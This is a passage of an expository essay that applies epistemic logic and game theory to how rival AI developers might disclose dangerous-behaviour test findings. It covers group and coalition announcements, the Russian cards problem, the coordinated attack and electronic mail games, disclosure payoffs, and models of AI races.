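Half of the conjecture is true. Galimullin and Alechina prove that waiting to hear G never gives the others an outcome they could not have had by speaking at the same time, even though it lets them report things they have only just learned. So if they could spoil G's plan by replying, they could also have spoiled it by speaking at the same time as G. Suppose an outsider would learn χ from G's announcement of ψ. By the reduction axiom for knowledge, the outsider already knows that χ will hold if someone truthfully announces ψ. The outsider can say so while G speaks, and the combined effect is the same as announcing ψ and then χ. For instance, Cath can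 say to Bob, "If you tell me that we haven't passed Manchester, I'll know it."

The other half is false, because hearing G can take something away from the others. Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a counterexample in *The Expressivity of Quantified Group Announcements*, with three agents, called X, Y and Z here, and six worlds in a row. Some fact is true at worlds 1, 3 and 5 and false at 2, 4 and 6, and the actual world is 3. X cannot tell worlds 1 to 5 apart but can tell them from 6. Y can tell every pair of worlds apart except 1 and 2, and 4 and 5. Z can tell every pair apart except 5 and 6.

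Y and Z want to delete worlds 1 and 6 and keep the other four. X would then think it possible that Y knows the fact is false (as at world 2) and possible that Y is unsure (as at world 4). If everyone speaks at once, Y can delete world 6 and Z can delete world 1. X cannot stop them, because X can only delete world 6 or nothing.

X can stop Y and Z by speaking first and deleting world 6, but not by speaking at the same time as they do. Once 6 is gone, the remaining row is symmetrical around world 3, so 1 and 5 are duplicates, and so are 2 and 4. Previously 1 and 5 differed because Z knew the fact at 1 but not at 5, where Z could not rule out 6. Now Z knows it at both. Every statement that is true at 5 is also true at 1, so Y and Z can no longer delete one and keep the other.

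Alechina and colleagues describe these agents as having forgotten how to play. If the language lets agents refer back to what was true at the start, they can still separate the two worlds, and Alechina and colleagues show that group announcements can then express everything that coalition announcements can. Without memory, the relation between the two logics is only partly known. *Groups Versus Coalitions* (French, Galimullin and colleagues, 2019) proves that group announcement logic can express a property that coalition announcement logic cannot, and leaves open whether the converse is true.

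The counterexample matters little for developers, because they can always refer to what they knew earlier. It cannot arise in the four-world square. Each world there has a different combination of p and q, so no announcement can make two of them duplicates, and the conjectured equivalence holds.

Timing can still matter in the square for a different reason. Suppose A wants C to learn exactly one of the two results, while B wants C to learn both or neither. A gets its way if exactly one of them speaks. Neither A, by choosing a row of the table, nor B, by choosing a column, can guarantee the outcome it wants. Whichever of them finds out first what the other will say can get its way. So even when A cannot force a goal, its opponents may be unable to force the opposite.

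An agreement between developers also has to cover every round of announcements. A and B together can force an outcome in which C learns p but nothing about q, since A can speak while B keeps quiet. If A acts alone in the first round and B joins only in the second, they can no longer guarantee this outcome, because B may already have published its result. Galimullin and Alechina prove that the members of a coalition may be unable to force by acting in turn what they can force by acting jointly.

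Galimullin and Alechina leave open whether a coalition can force more in two rounds than in one. They expect that it can, because in the second round the coalition can respond to what its opponents said in the first. With group announcements, a second round can't force anything more, as the theorem on merging successive announcements shows.

### How much there is to compute

The table above has only four cells for the two developers. In general, an agent who can distinguish k groups of worlds has 2^(k−1) strategies, because it must keep the group containing the actual world and can keep or drop each of the others. A developer with five yes-or-no test results has 32 possible sets of results, and so 2^31 strategies, or about two billion.

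Galimullin and colleagues give an algorithm that tries each of the coalition's strategies against each of its opponents' strategies. It reuses the same memory for each pair, so it needs little memory but may take a great deal of time. They prove that checking a formula with ⟨[G]⟩ against a given model is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ⟨G⟩. Their hardness proof needs only two agents, one who knows everything and one who can tell no worlds apart. An auditor who has read everyone's results is much like the agent who knows everything, and has the most strategies to choose from.

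Positive goals are much easier to check. Testing one announcement, in which each member of the coalition says everything it knows, is enough, and this takes only polynomial time. The test for secrets also makes it easy to check whether the coalition can keep one person ignorant of one fact. The computationally demanding goals are those that combine knowledge for some people with ignorance for others.

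Questions about all possible models are harder still. *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* proves that, for coalition announcements too, whether some model makes a given formula true is undecidable with two or more agents, though it is decidable with one. The undecidability proof relies on the fact that no algorithm can always tell whether a given set of coloured tiles can cover an infinite grid with matching edges.

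Adding common knowledge makes the problem harder. Galimullin and Kuijer (2023), in *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ₁¹-hard*, prove that no program can even list all the formulas that are true in every model, so no finite set of axioms and rules can generate them all.

A and B can still answer a question about their own situation, because checking a formula against a finite model always terminates. But there can be no general-purpose program that takes any disclosure policy written in this language and certifies that it works in every possible situation.

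### Telling the outsider only that someone found something

Suppose A and B are willing to let C know that at least one of them found a dangerous behaviour, but do not want C to know which. They need to delete 00 and keep the other three worlds. They cannot do this with public statements that each of them knows to be true.

A must keep the bottom row to keep world 01, and B must keep the right-hand column to keep world 10. World 00 is in both, so it survives too. Any joint announcement keeps a rectangle of worlds, where the rows A keeps cross the columns B keeps, and 11, 10 and 01 do not form one. Taking turns does not help, because A and B could replace any series of announcements with a single joint one.

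A knows that at least one of them found something, but saying so would reveal p, because A could know this only by knowing p. The hedge "p or not q" would reveal p for the same reason.

An auditor who has read both sets of results can make the announcement alone, because the auditor can tell all four worlds apart and so can delete 00. C then learns that at least one developer has a finding, but not which one. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, might be able to fill the auditor's role.

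B learns more than C. As in the earlier example of the auditor's "p or q", B knows that q is false and so infers p, which is A's finding, while A learns nothing about B's result. If A and B instead swapped results in private, so that either could make the announcement, both companies would know both results.

| What happens at 10 | What A learns | What B learns | What C learns |
|---|---|---|---|
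| A and B publish their results | q is false | p is true | both results |
| A and B swap results privately, then one announces "at least one of us" | q is false | p is true | at least one found something |
| The auditor announces "at least one of them" | nothing about q | p is true | at least one found something |

The auditor's announcement also makes A's secret easier to expose. Before the announcement, B could say that its own tests were clean without telling C anything about A. Afterwards, the same statement leaves only world 10, so C learns A's secret. By the test above, B and C now have distributed knowledge of p, so A can no longer guarantee that C stays ignorant of it.

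A coalition can force the outcome in which C knows that there is a finding but not whose it is only if it includes A, B and the auditor. Without the auditor, nobody can delete only 00. If B is outside the coalition, it may announce that its tests were clean, and if A is outside, it may announce p.

More developers make the secret safer. Suppose a third developer, D, also found nothing, and the auditor announces that at least one of the three has a finding. B then knows only that A, D or both found something. B and D would have to share their results to work out that it was A. C will not find out either if A and the auditor say no more and at least one of B and D stays silent.

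### How two card players do it without an intermediary

In the Russian cards problem, Anne (who holds cards 0, 1 and 2) and Bill (3, 4 and 5) can use public announcements to tell each other their cards without Cath (who holds 6) learning who has any of the other cards.

Suppose Anne opens by saying that either she or Bill holds 012. Bill would learn her hand, but so would Cath. The announcement fails for the same reason as A's hedged statement, because Anne never knows Bill's hand at the start and so could know the statement to be true only by holding 012 herself. She needs a statement that she could also have made with other hands, such as her list of five hands (012, 034, 056, 135 and 246).

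Anne does not know which cards Bill has, but she can be sure that he will identify her hand. Bill could be unsure between two hands on the list only if neither contained any of his three cards, so both would have to come from the other four. Any two three-card hands drawn from four cards share at least two cards. No two hands on Anne's list share more than one, so Bill can always rule out every hand but Anne's.

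She can also be sure that Cath will not learn who holds any of the other cards. Cath can rule out only the hands that contain her own card, which leaves the following:

| Cath's card | Hands she cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 135, 246 |
| 1 | 034, 056, 246 |
| 2 | 034, 056, 135 |
| 3 | 012, 056, 246 |
| 4 | 012, 056, 135 |
| 5 | 012, 034, 246 |
| 6 | 012, 034, 135 |

The earlier argument for card 6 works in every row, because each card Cath does not hold is in at least one remaining hand and missing from at least one other.

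Anne's announcement reduces the possible deals from 140 to 20, four for each hand on her list. In all 20, Bill knows Anne's hand and Cath does not know who holds any card but her own. It is therefore common knowledge that the announcement worked and was safe. Bill's reply that Cath has card 6 then leaves three deals, one for each hand in the last row of the table.

Cath cannot break the secret by speaking. Anything she truthfully says deletes only deals she has already ruled out, so she learns nothing from it. Since there are no other players, Anne and Bill can force the result as well as achieve it. They could not force it if a fourth person had seen the cards. *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* mentions versions of the problem with other deals that need three or more announcements.

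Anne succeeds where developer A fails for two reasons. First, she could hold any of 35 hands, so she can name her real one together with four decoys. A's tests either found a dangerous behaviour or did not, so the only decoy for "found" is "not found", and an announcement that included both would give no information. Second, Bill can rule out decoys that Cath can't, because no card can be in two hands and he holds three cards to her one. In the square, B can't infer anything about A's model from what it knows about its own.

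Developers could use the same method if their findings were more detailed and overlapped with what their peers already knew. Suppose exactly one of three attack techniques works against a certain kind of model, and A knows that it is the first. B's tests have ruled out the second technique, and C has tested nothing. If A announces that the working technique is the first or the second, B learns which it is and C does not. But A can be sure of this only if it knows what B has ruled out. Anne's list, by contrast, works whichever three cards Bill holds.

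The logic models what Anne knows, but not how she chooses her statement. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch sketch a procedure in which Anne builds the list around her real hand and then shuffles the five hands. Without the shuffling, anyone who knew the procedure could identify her hand from its place on the list. Even with the shuffling, Cath could learn one of Anne's cards if she knew the procedure as sketched. Card 0 appears in three of the hands and every other card in two, and the card that appears three times always comes from Anne's real hand, so Cath would conclude that Anne has card 0. Anne can avoid this by choosing at random from all the lists with this pattern that include her hand.

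## When a disclosure becomes common knowledge

In the logics described so far, every statement reaches all the agents at the same moment, and everyone knows that it does. But developers communicate by email, phone and reports posted on websites. An email can get lost or arrive late, and people may not read a report. Such a disclosure can inform everyone without becoming common knowledge.

### What a confirmation adds

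Computer scientists study this with the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. Halpern and Moses show that the generals will never be able to attack, even if every messenger gets through.

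In the companies' version of the generals' problem, A has found p and emails B to propose that both companies hold back their next models. Neither company wants to hold back alone, and any email may fail to arrive. Each company's system automatically confirms every email it receives, including confirmations. Ep means that A and B both know p, E²p means that both know Ep, and so on.

| Last email to arrive | What it adds | Level reached | What is still missing |
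|---|---|---|---|
| A's report of p | B knows p | Ep | A does not know that B knows p |
| First confirmation, from B | A knows that B knows p | E²p | B does not know that A knows this |
| Second confirmation, from A | B knows that A knows that B knows p | E³p | A does not know that B knows this |
| Third confirmation, from B | A knows that B knows that A knows that B knows p | E⁴p | B does not know that A knows this |

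Each email that arrives adds at most one level. Common knowledge requires all of them, so no number of confirmations is enough.

Halpern and Moses prove that the missing levels matter if neither side will accept any risk of acting alone. Suppose some plan guaranteed joint action after a certain number of messages. Whoever sends the last message has to act without knowing whether it arrived. Since nobody acts alone under this plan, the receiver must act even if the last message does not arrive, so the plan would work without it. By the same reasoning, the plan would work without the message before that, and so on until no messages are left. But B would then never have heard of the proposal, so no such plan can exist.

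They also prove, more generally, that if messages may fail to arrive, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. For example, two people who can see the same clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. In the same way, A and B could have common knowledge that a report from A is due today, but emailing the report could not give them common knowledge of its findings.

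### When messages are only late

Suppose instead that A's email is certain to arrive, either at once or a day later, but does not say when A sent it. A can't be sure that B knows p until a day after sending it. B may have received the email at once, so B must wait a day after receiving it to be sure that A knows that B knows p. But the email may also have arrived a day late, so A must wait two days after sending it to be sure that B has finished waiting. Every further "A knows that B knows" takes another day. Halpern and Moses conclude that p never becomes common knowledge, even though B knows it within a day.

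If A includes the time of sending in the email, p becomes common knowledge one day after A sends it, provided that the companies' clocks agree and both know that delivery takes at most a day. The email needs this timestamp because the delay is uncertain, and would not need it if delivery always took exactly one day.

No two clocks agree perfectly, and listeners take slightly different amounts of time to understand what they hear. Halpern and Moses accept that, strictly speaking, people can therefore never gain common knowledge of anything new, even from a speech to a crowd. But they add that few tasks need such precision. It is often enough that everyone learns the fact within some short interval, knows that everyone else will learn it within such an interval, and so on.

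*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) changes the definition of common knowledge instead. When A sends an email, A must know that B, on receiving it, will know that A knew when sending it, and so on. A note carried by pigeon can produce common knowledge in this sense even if the flight can take anywhere from seven to eight hours, as long as pigeons always arrive.

Whether this is good enough depends on the task. In one of their examples, a general learns around noon that conditions will be right for an attack at sundown, and sends a messenger who will take one to two hours. Each general needs an hour to prepare. Neither has an accurate clock, but both can safely start preparing when they send or receive the message. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) describes a harder case, with no agreed time of attack and a heavy penalty for every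 second that a general attacks alone. The message arrives either at once or a few seconds later. The sender wants to wait until the receiver has certainly started, and the receiver wants to wait until the sender has. No pair of starting times suits both, so neither ever attacks. Two developers planning to act together would therefore do well to agree on a date.

A date does not help if the email may never arrive, and nor does the new definition.

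### Almost common knowledge

Halpern and Moses's generals refuse to take any risk. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that even players who accept a small risk can fail to coordinate after a few confirmations. Morris and Shin retell Rubinstein's argument with the two generals, and it also applies to A and B.

Suppose each company gains 1 if both hold back their models and p is true. A company gets 0 if it releases its model, and loses 9 if it holds back alone or when p is false. Holding back is then worthwhile only if a company is at least 90% sure that p is true and that the other will hold back too. Before A ran its tests, p had a 50% chance of being true. A sends an email only if p is true, each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the confirmations continue until an email is lost.

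If B receives nothing, B thinks it about 99% likely that p is false, and releases its model.

Suppose A has found p but receives no confirmation. Either A's email got lost (a 1% chance), or it arrived and B's confirmation got lost (a 0.99% chance). So A thinks there is a 50.3% chance that B heard nothing and will release. This leaves at most a 49.7% chance that B will hold back, so A releases too.

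Suppose B has A's email but no reply to its own confirmation. By the same calculation, B thinks it 50.3% likely that A never got the confirmation. In that case A will release, as we have just seen, so B releases as well. The argument repeats at every later stage, so neither company ever holds back, even though on average 99 emails arrive before one gets lost and each adds a level of knowledge.

This is hard to believe as a prediction about people. In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) imagines a general telling his queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack". He cites several experiments on close variants of the problem in which many people do the equivalent of attacking after a limited number of messages. Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common belief in each other's rationality: each believes the other is rational, believes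 that the other believes this, and so on without end. He constructs models without this assumption in which both players are rational and act together after finitely many messages. For instance, A might hold back after three emails because it expects any sensible company to do so by then.

This shows that a few confirmations can be enough, but it doesn't show how many B will want. If A thinks three are enough and B is waiting for five, A may still hold back alone.

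### Being sure enough

A more dependable solution uses fewer messages. It relies on what Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, called common p-belief. Here p is a probability, not A's finding. A statement is common p-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least p, everyone assigns a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end.

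As with common knowledge, we don't need to check an endless list. It is enough to find an event such that, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p both that it has happened and that the statement is true.

If A sends one email and B's system does not confirm it, A thinks it 99% likely that the email arrived. When it does arrive, B is certain that it has, and both companies know A's finding. The finding is therefore common 0.99-belief. Since each company needs to be only 90% sure of the other, they can follow a plan in which A holds back its release once it has sent the email and B does the same once it has received it. When A has a finding, there is a 1% chance that the email does not arrive and A holds back alone. The plan works only if each company expects the other to follow it, because if each expected the other to release, both would release.

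Morris and Shin show that when there is no limit on confirmations, the finding never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because one company is always waiting for a reply and thinks it slightly more likely than not that its last email got lost. If nobody expects a reply, silence is no reason to think an email got lost.

Confirmations do no harm if the companies have bound themselves beforehand to hold back after a single email, or if a company loses as much by releasing alone as by holding back alone. If both losses are 9, a company needs to be only about 47% sure that the other will hold back, so A's 49.7% is enough.

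An intermediary can also help. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a mediator who informs both players in the same way, so that neither has to wait for the other's reply. Suppose the auditor sends the same notice about p to A and B, and each copy has a 1% chance of being lost. A company that receives the notice is then 99% sure that the other has it too. With a threshold of 90%, the arrangement works as long as no more than a tenth of the notices are lost.

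Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that Rubinstein's result can also arise when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet together. Separate briefings, each for only some of the companies, may therefore fail where a single meeting of all of them would work.

### When C does not know whether anyone spoke

Suppose A phones B and tells it p. Both are on the line, so no message between them is lost, but C does not know whether the call took place. We can represent this with an action model, the current term for the action structures of Baltag and colleagues.

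The two events in this case are "A tells B p", which is possible only in worlds where p is true, and "nothing happens", which is possible in any world. A and B can tell these events apart, but C cannot. To update the model, we pair each world with every event that is possible there. An agent can tell two pairs apart only if it could tell apart their worlds or their events. Van Ditmarsch works through a two-agent example that gives three worlds.

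With A, B and C there are six worlds. Four are the original worlds with no call, and the other two, 11* and 10*, are 11 and 10 with a call. The actual world is 10*.

- A cannot rule out 11* or 10*. A knows p and knows that B knows it, but still does not know whether q is true.
- B can rule out everything except 10*. B knows both results.
- C cannot rule out any of the six. C does not know whether p is true, or whether B knows.

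Before the call, C knew that B was ignorant of A's result. This has stopped being true, and C cannot tell that it has.

To find out what is common knowledge between A and B, we follow only their lines. From 10*, these lead to 11* and no further. Since p is true at both worlds, C_{a,b} p holds. But C's lines lead to every world, including those where p is false, so C_N p does not hold. A and B also have common knowledge that C does not know p.

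The result changes if C knows more about the call or suspects less. In *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values*, Baltag and Smets (2025) call an exchange semi-public when only some agents receive the data but this fact is common knowledge. The private talks described earlier were semi-public, since outsiders could see them but not hear them. A fully private exchange, such as a hack that nobody suspects, is the other extreme.

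| How B learns p | Is p common knowledge between A and B? | What C thinks about B | Is p common knowledge among all three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A announces it publicly | yes | C knows that B knows p | yes |
| C sees A hand over its results | yes | C knows that B knows A's result, but not what it is | no |
| A phones B, and C is unsure whether it did | yes | C does not know whether B knows A's result | no |
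| A phones B, and C is sure that it did not | yes | C wrongly believes that B does not know A's result | no |

Sharing a finding only within a closed group can give its members everything they need to act on it together, but it does not let them rely on anyone outside the group, such as a regulator that would have to enforce a pause.

Acting together may also reveal the secret. If A and B both visibly hold back their models, and C knows that they would do so only if p were true, C can infer p. The joint action then has the same effect as a public announcement.

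### Readers who misunderstand the report or miss it

A report may not produce common knowledge of its contents even if everyone opens it at the same moment. Suppose A describes its finding, p, in technical language, and B and C both understand it. If B thinks C may have mistaken the passage for a routine remark, p is not common knowledge.

Small differences of interpretation can also prevent joint action. Morris and Shin point to work by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme in which each player receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of what joint action is worth, with the same consequences as in the electronic mail game. Two developers might read the same report and each form its own estimate of the danger. A developer whose estimate only just justifies holding back must consider that the other's may be slightly too low, so it will want a higher estimate before it holds back. The other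 developer will foresee this and raise its own requirement, and so on.

The problem is worse if the developers also have to choose how much to do. Suppose a finding is equally likely to be serious or minor, and A and B each decide how many days to delay a release. Both would like a longer delay for a serious finding, but each chooses its delay to match the other's as closely as possible. A knows how serious the finding is, and B misreads A's report 1% of the time. To allow for B's mistakes, A makes the difference between its long and short delays only 98% as large as B's. B likewise makes its difference 98% as large as A's. The only difference that satisfies both conditions is zero, so they choose the same delay whether the finding is serious or minor.

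Morris and Shin derive this result from a story about two generals who want to meet somewhere along a street and have slightly different information about the weather. The result holds for any nonzero chance of error, but it depends on a continuous range of choices. With a short list of fixed delays, a small enough chance of error does no harm, so developers could agree on such a list beforehand.

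Others may not notice the report. Van Ditmarsch observes that "announcement" has a legal sense, in which everyone is supposed to have heard and is liable even if they did not. A report on a company's website may be an announcement in this legal sense but not in the logical one.

The size of the audience then matters. Suppose each listener independently has a 99% chance of noticing A's report, and joint action requires A and all the listeners. With ten listeners, A can be 90.4% sure that all of them noticed, which just meets the 90% threshold. With eleven, the figure drops to 89.5%. If each listener has only a 90% chance of noticing, the threshold is met with one listener but not with two.

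### Publishing one agreed text

A and B could deal with some of these problems by publishing a single agreed text at a time fixed in advance. Neither would have to go first, and the fixed time would provide the date that A's email lacked. Readers would not have to compare two reports written in different terms, and they would be less likely to miss half of the information. If readers have a 90% chance of noticing any given publication, independently of the others, 81% will see both of two separate reports, but 90% will see a joint one.

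If A and B arrange this by email, they face the generals' problem again, because whoever sends the final agreement cannot be sure it arrived. They can avoid this if each gives a signed copy to an intermediary that publishes the text only once it has both. If a copy gets lost, the intermediary publishes nothing, so neither company discloses alone.

C may not read the agreed text or understand it as A and B intended, and may doubt that others have. A live briefing would help more, since attendees can see who else is there and hear one another's questions. But people who don't attend may still not know what A and B said.

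## Whether rival developers would choose to disclose

A fixed date and an agreed text help only developers that want to publish. Group and coalition announcement logic describe what A and B could bring about by speaking, whether or not speaking is in their interest. To predict what they will say, we also need to know what each wants and what each expects the other to do.

### Announcements as moves in a game

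Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch (2010), in *What will they say?*, introduced public announcement games, in which each agent has a goal, a formula it would like to be true. As in coalition announcement logic, the agents speak simultaneously and can say only what they know. An agent's payoff is 1 if its goal is true after the joint announcement, and 0 otherwise. All the agents know one another's goals.

In their main example, Ann knows whether p is true, Bill knows whether q is true, and both know that at least one of the two is true. That leaves the worlds 11, 10 and 01. This is the developers' square, without the outsider, after the auditor announces that at least one developer found a dangerous behaviour. For this example, let the actual world be 11. Ann cannot rule out 10, and Bill cannot rule out 01.

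Ann does not want Bill to learn whether p is true unless she learns whether q is true. Bill wants the same protection for his own secret. Each can either reveal the secret or say nothing informative, which gives four outcomes (Ann's payoff comes first):

| | Bill says nothing | Bill says q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says nothing | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann says p | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only Ann speaks, Bill learns her secret and she learns nothing, so she does not achieve her goal. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria, one in which both speak and one in which neither does.

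Silence is safer, though, because it gives Ann a payoff of 1 whatever Bill does, while speaking gives her 1 only if Bill speaks too. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the alternatives. Both speaking is still an equilibrium, but only because Ann gains nothing by staying silent if Bill speaks.

### Not knowing which game it is

Ann does not know that this table applies. If the actual world were 10, Bill could not truthfully say q. He would already know p, because at least one of the two statements is true. Whatever Ann said, whether she achieved her goal would then depend only on whether Bill said "not q".

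A Nash equilibrium assumes the players have common knowledge of the game. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch therefore combine the tables for all the worlds into a single game. Ann now chooses a plan for what to say if p is true and what to say if it is false, and her payoff is the average over all the worlds. Her plan has to cover the case where p is false, even though she knows that p is true, because Bill does not know this and what he does depends on what he expects her to say in either case. This game has the same equilibria as a Bayesian game, the standard model of players with private information, if each player treats all the worlds they cannot rule out as equally likely.

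Each player has four plans: always reveal the result, never reveal it, reveal it only if positive, or reveal it only if negative. In the three-world example, eight of the sixteen combinations of plans are equilibria. In the full square, where 00 is also possible, the only two equilibria are that both players always reveal their results and that neither ever does.

This version is closest to the case of the two developers, and it seems to exclude the natural policy of announcing a dangerous behaviour and saying nothing about a clean result. But the payoffs treat silence as uninformative, because saying nothing deletes no worlds. If B knew that A followed this policy, B could infer from A's silence that A's tests were clean, and the game leaves out this inference.

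Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch also prove that the players can never have common knowledge that a particular set of informative statements is an equilibrium. For A and B to have common knowledge that A will say p, A would have to know p at every world in the model, so announcing p would delete no worlds. But they can have common knowledge of a plan, such as "each of us will publish its result, whatever it is". An agreement between developers should therefore name the tests whose results they will publish, not the results themselves, because an agreement to publish A's dangerous finding would already disclose it.

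### Developers that only want to inform

The choice is much easier for a player with a positive goal, which never requires anyone's ignorance. Such a player can do no better than to say everything it knows. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch conclude that if all the goals are positive, everyone saying everything is an equilibrium at every world. So if A and B wanted only to make sure that C knew about any dangers, both could publish everything they knew. Ann's goal is not positive, because Bill's ignorance is one way of satisfying it.

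This conclusion assumes that developers lose nothing by disclosing. Suppose A and B both know about the same flaw, perhaps in a component they both use, and both want C to know about it. Each gains 1 if C finds out, but a developer that publishes loses c, which is less than 1. One report is enough, so each would rather let the other write it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the equilibrium where both developers behave alike, each publishes with probability 1 − c, and the chance that neither does is c². If c is 0.5, there is a 25% chance that C never hears about the flaw. With ten developers, the chance rises to 46%, because each is more likely to leave the job to another.

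### When speaking has a cost

Ann and Bill's original game has no costs, so the results in this part are additions to it. With the same cost c added, each player gets 1 − c if both speak, but Ann gets 1 if she stays silent while Bill speaks. Mutual disclosure therefore stops being an equilibrium for any c above zero, and each player does better by staying silent whatever the other does.

A tiny cost has such a large effect because Ann's goal gives her no reason to want an exchange. She wants to avoid giving away her secret for nothing, and is content to learn Bill's and keep her own.

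Developers will bear the cost only if disclosure brings them something. Let v be a benefit that each of them gets only if both disclose. For example, a regulator that has seen both sets of results might write a rule that binds both companies. Let g be what a silent developer gains when the other speaks, such as customers who leave the rival, or free use of the rival's research. If mutual silence is worth zero, the payoffs are:

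| | B stays silent | B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 0, 0 | g, −c |
| A discloses | −c, g | v − c, v − c |

With c above zero, mutual silence is always an equilibrium, because a developer that speaks alone pays c and gets nothing. Whether mutual disclosure is also an equilibrium depends on whether v − c is at least as large as g. The following examples all have a cost of 2:

| v | g | Payoff from joint disclosure (v − c) | What kind of game it is |
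|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 | Coordination game: each discloses if it expects the other to |
| 10 | 9 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma: silence always pays, but both would prefer joint disclosure |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | No dilemma for the developers: silence always pays, and both prefer joint silence |

In the last case, the developers' silence may still harm everyone else, since v includes only the benefit to the developers.

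In a coordination game, A should disclose if it thinks the chance that B will disclose is at least c/(v − g). This threshold is one in three in the top row of the table, and would be two in three if g were 7 instead of 4. It has the same role as the 90% in the electronic mail game, so common knowledge, or a sufficiently strong common belief, that both will publish on a particular date can lead A and B to disclose when they would otherwise stay silent.

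If v − c is less than g, common knowledge cannot lead A and B to disclose. Even if they had common knowledge of both findings, all the payoffs, and the fact that both would gain from joint disclosure, they would also have common knowledge that each does better by staying silent.

Common knowledge among outsiders can still help by changing the payoffs. If every customer knows that A published its results and B refused to, and knows that other customers know it, B may lose business instead of gaining it. This reduces g, perhaps below zero.

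The payoffs also change if A and B expect to make the same choice repeatedly. Suppose they agree to disclose in every round, and to stop permanently if either breaks the agreement. Let joint disclosure be worth 8 to each per round, and g be 10. Breaking the agreement then gains 2 immediately and loses 8 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if a payoff in the next round counts for at least 20% as much as the same payoff now.

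But A must be able to tell when B breaks the agreement. If the agreement covers only dangerous findings, A can't tell whether a silent B found nothing or is hiding something. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) studies a similar problem among firms that have promised to share security information. Each firm has its own imperfect evidence of whether the others are keeping their promises, and the firms tell one another what they have seen. The paper applies a 1998 theorem by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima to show that cooperation can last if this evidence is good enough to identify which firm broke its promise. To keep the reports honest, the arrangement makes each firm's future payoff independent of what it reports about the others.

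### Logics that put a price on information

Some recent logics do include costs, but their agents pay to obtain information, not to give it away.

In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents*, Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev (2024) consider agents that buy answers to yes-or-no questions from a reliable source. Each agent has a budget, and the price of a question can differ between agents. A group can also buy an answer together. The member with the lowest price asks the question, the members split that price equally, and only they hear the answer, although all other agents see that the group has asked.

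In their example, three countries want to know a fact about the universe and need a very expensive telescope to find out. The richest country has 15 units of money, but a telescope there would cost 30. The second has 10 units and could build one for 20. The poorest has 5 units and would also need 30. No country can afford a telescope alone, but the two richer countries can each pay 10 towards the one that costs 20. The poorest country then knows that the other two have the answer, but not what the answer is. It also learns that the second country had 10 units, when before it did not know whether the figure was 9 or 10.

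Developers A and B could buy a test together. Neither knows whether r, the statement that their models would behave dangerously if the models worked together, is true, and they might be able to afford a joint test only by sharing the cost. Outsiders who saw them commission the test would know that both companies had the answer.

In *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026), Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues attach to each piece of evidence the resources sufficient to obtain it. These can be money, time or energy, or something non-numerical, such as a security clearance. This separates what an agent could find out in principle from what it has the resources to find out. In one example, about distributed knowledge, the resource is the set of agents whose knowledge an observer would have to combine.

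Neither of these logics assigns a loss to making an announcement. Doing so would be harder, because what A loses by announcing p depends on who is listening and on what B says at the same time. If B reports a similar finding on the same day, A's customers have less reason to leave. A single value for each statement, like the one assigned to a question, could not capture this.

### When a finding reveals how capable a model is

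A safety finding can also show rivals how capable a model is, as when A reports to B that its model can break into well-defended computer systems. Whether this knowledge makes the competition between them more dangerous depends on what kind of race they are in.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, each competitor has a capability level and decides how much to invest in safety, and more investment reduces its performance. The competitor with the best performance wins, and the chance of a disaster depends only on how much the winner invested in safety. Armstrong and colleagues found that if the competitors are hostile enough to one another, learning one another's capabilities increases the danger.

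Emery and colleagues trace this result to the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and they vary how much a lead improves a competitor's chances. When capabilities are revealed, competitors that are far apart compete less, but those that are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. The second effect is stronger if a small lead is nearly decisive, which makes the race more dangerous than when each competitor knows only its own capabilities. If luck matters more, cutting corners brings less advantage, and revealing capabilities often makes the race safer.

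They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the danger depends on the loser's precautions, the riskier the race becomes. This is because the loser is likely to be the weaker competitor, which takes fewer precautions, and because each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's investment in safety.

If A and B are close rivals in a decisive race, they might therefore want to publish the dangerous behaviours they find without the scores that would show who is ahead. The bidder who reveals that she has at least £10 makes the same kind of partial disclosure. This works only if the behaviours do not reveal the scores, and a finding that a model can carry out a difficult attack may well do so.

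In both of these models, each competitor decides only once how much to invest in safety, so it cannot respond if its rival slows down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows such responses. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means the firms advance only as fast as safety research.

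Openness helps firms sustain pacing in one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each firm sees its rival's internal progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys its AI model, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, at intermediate levels of risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

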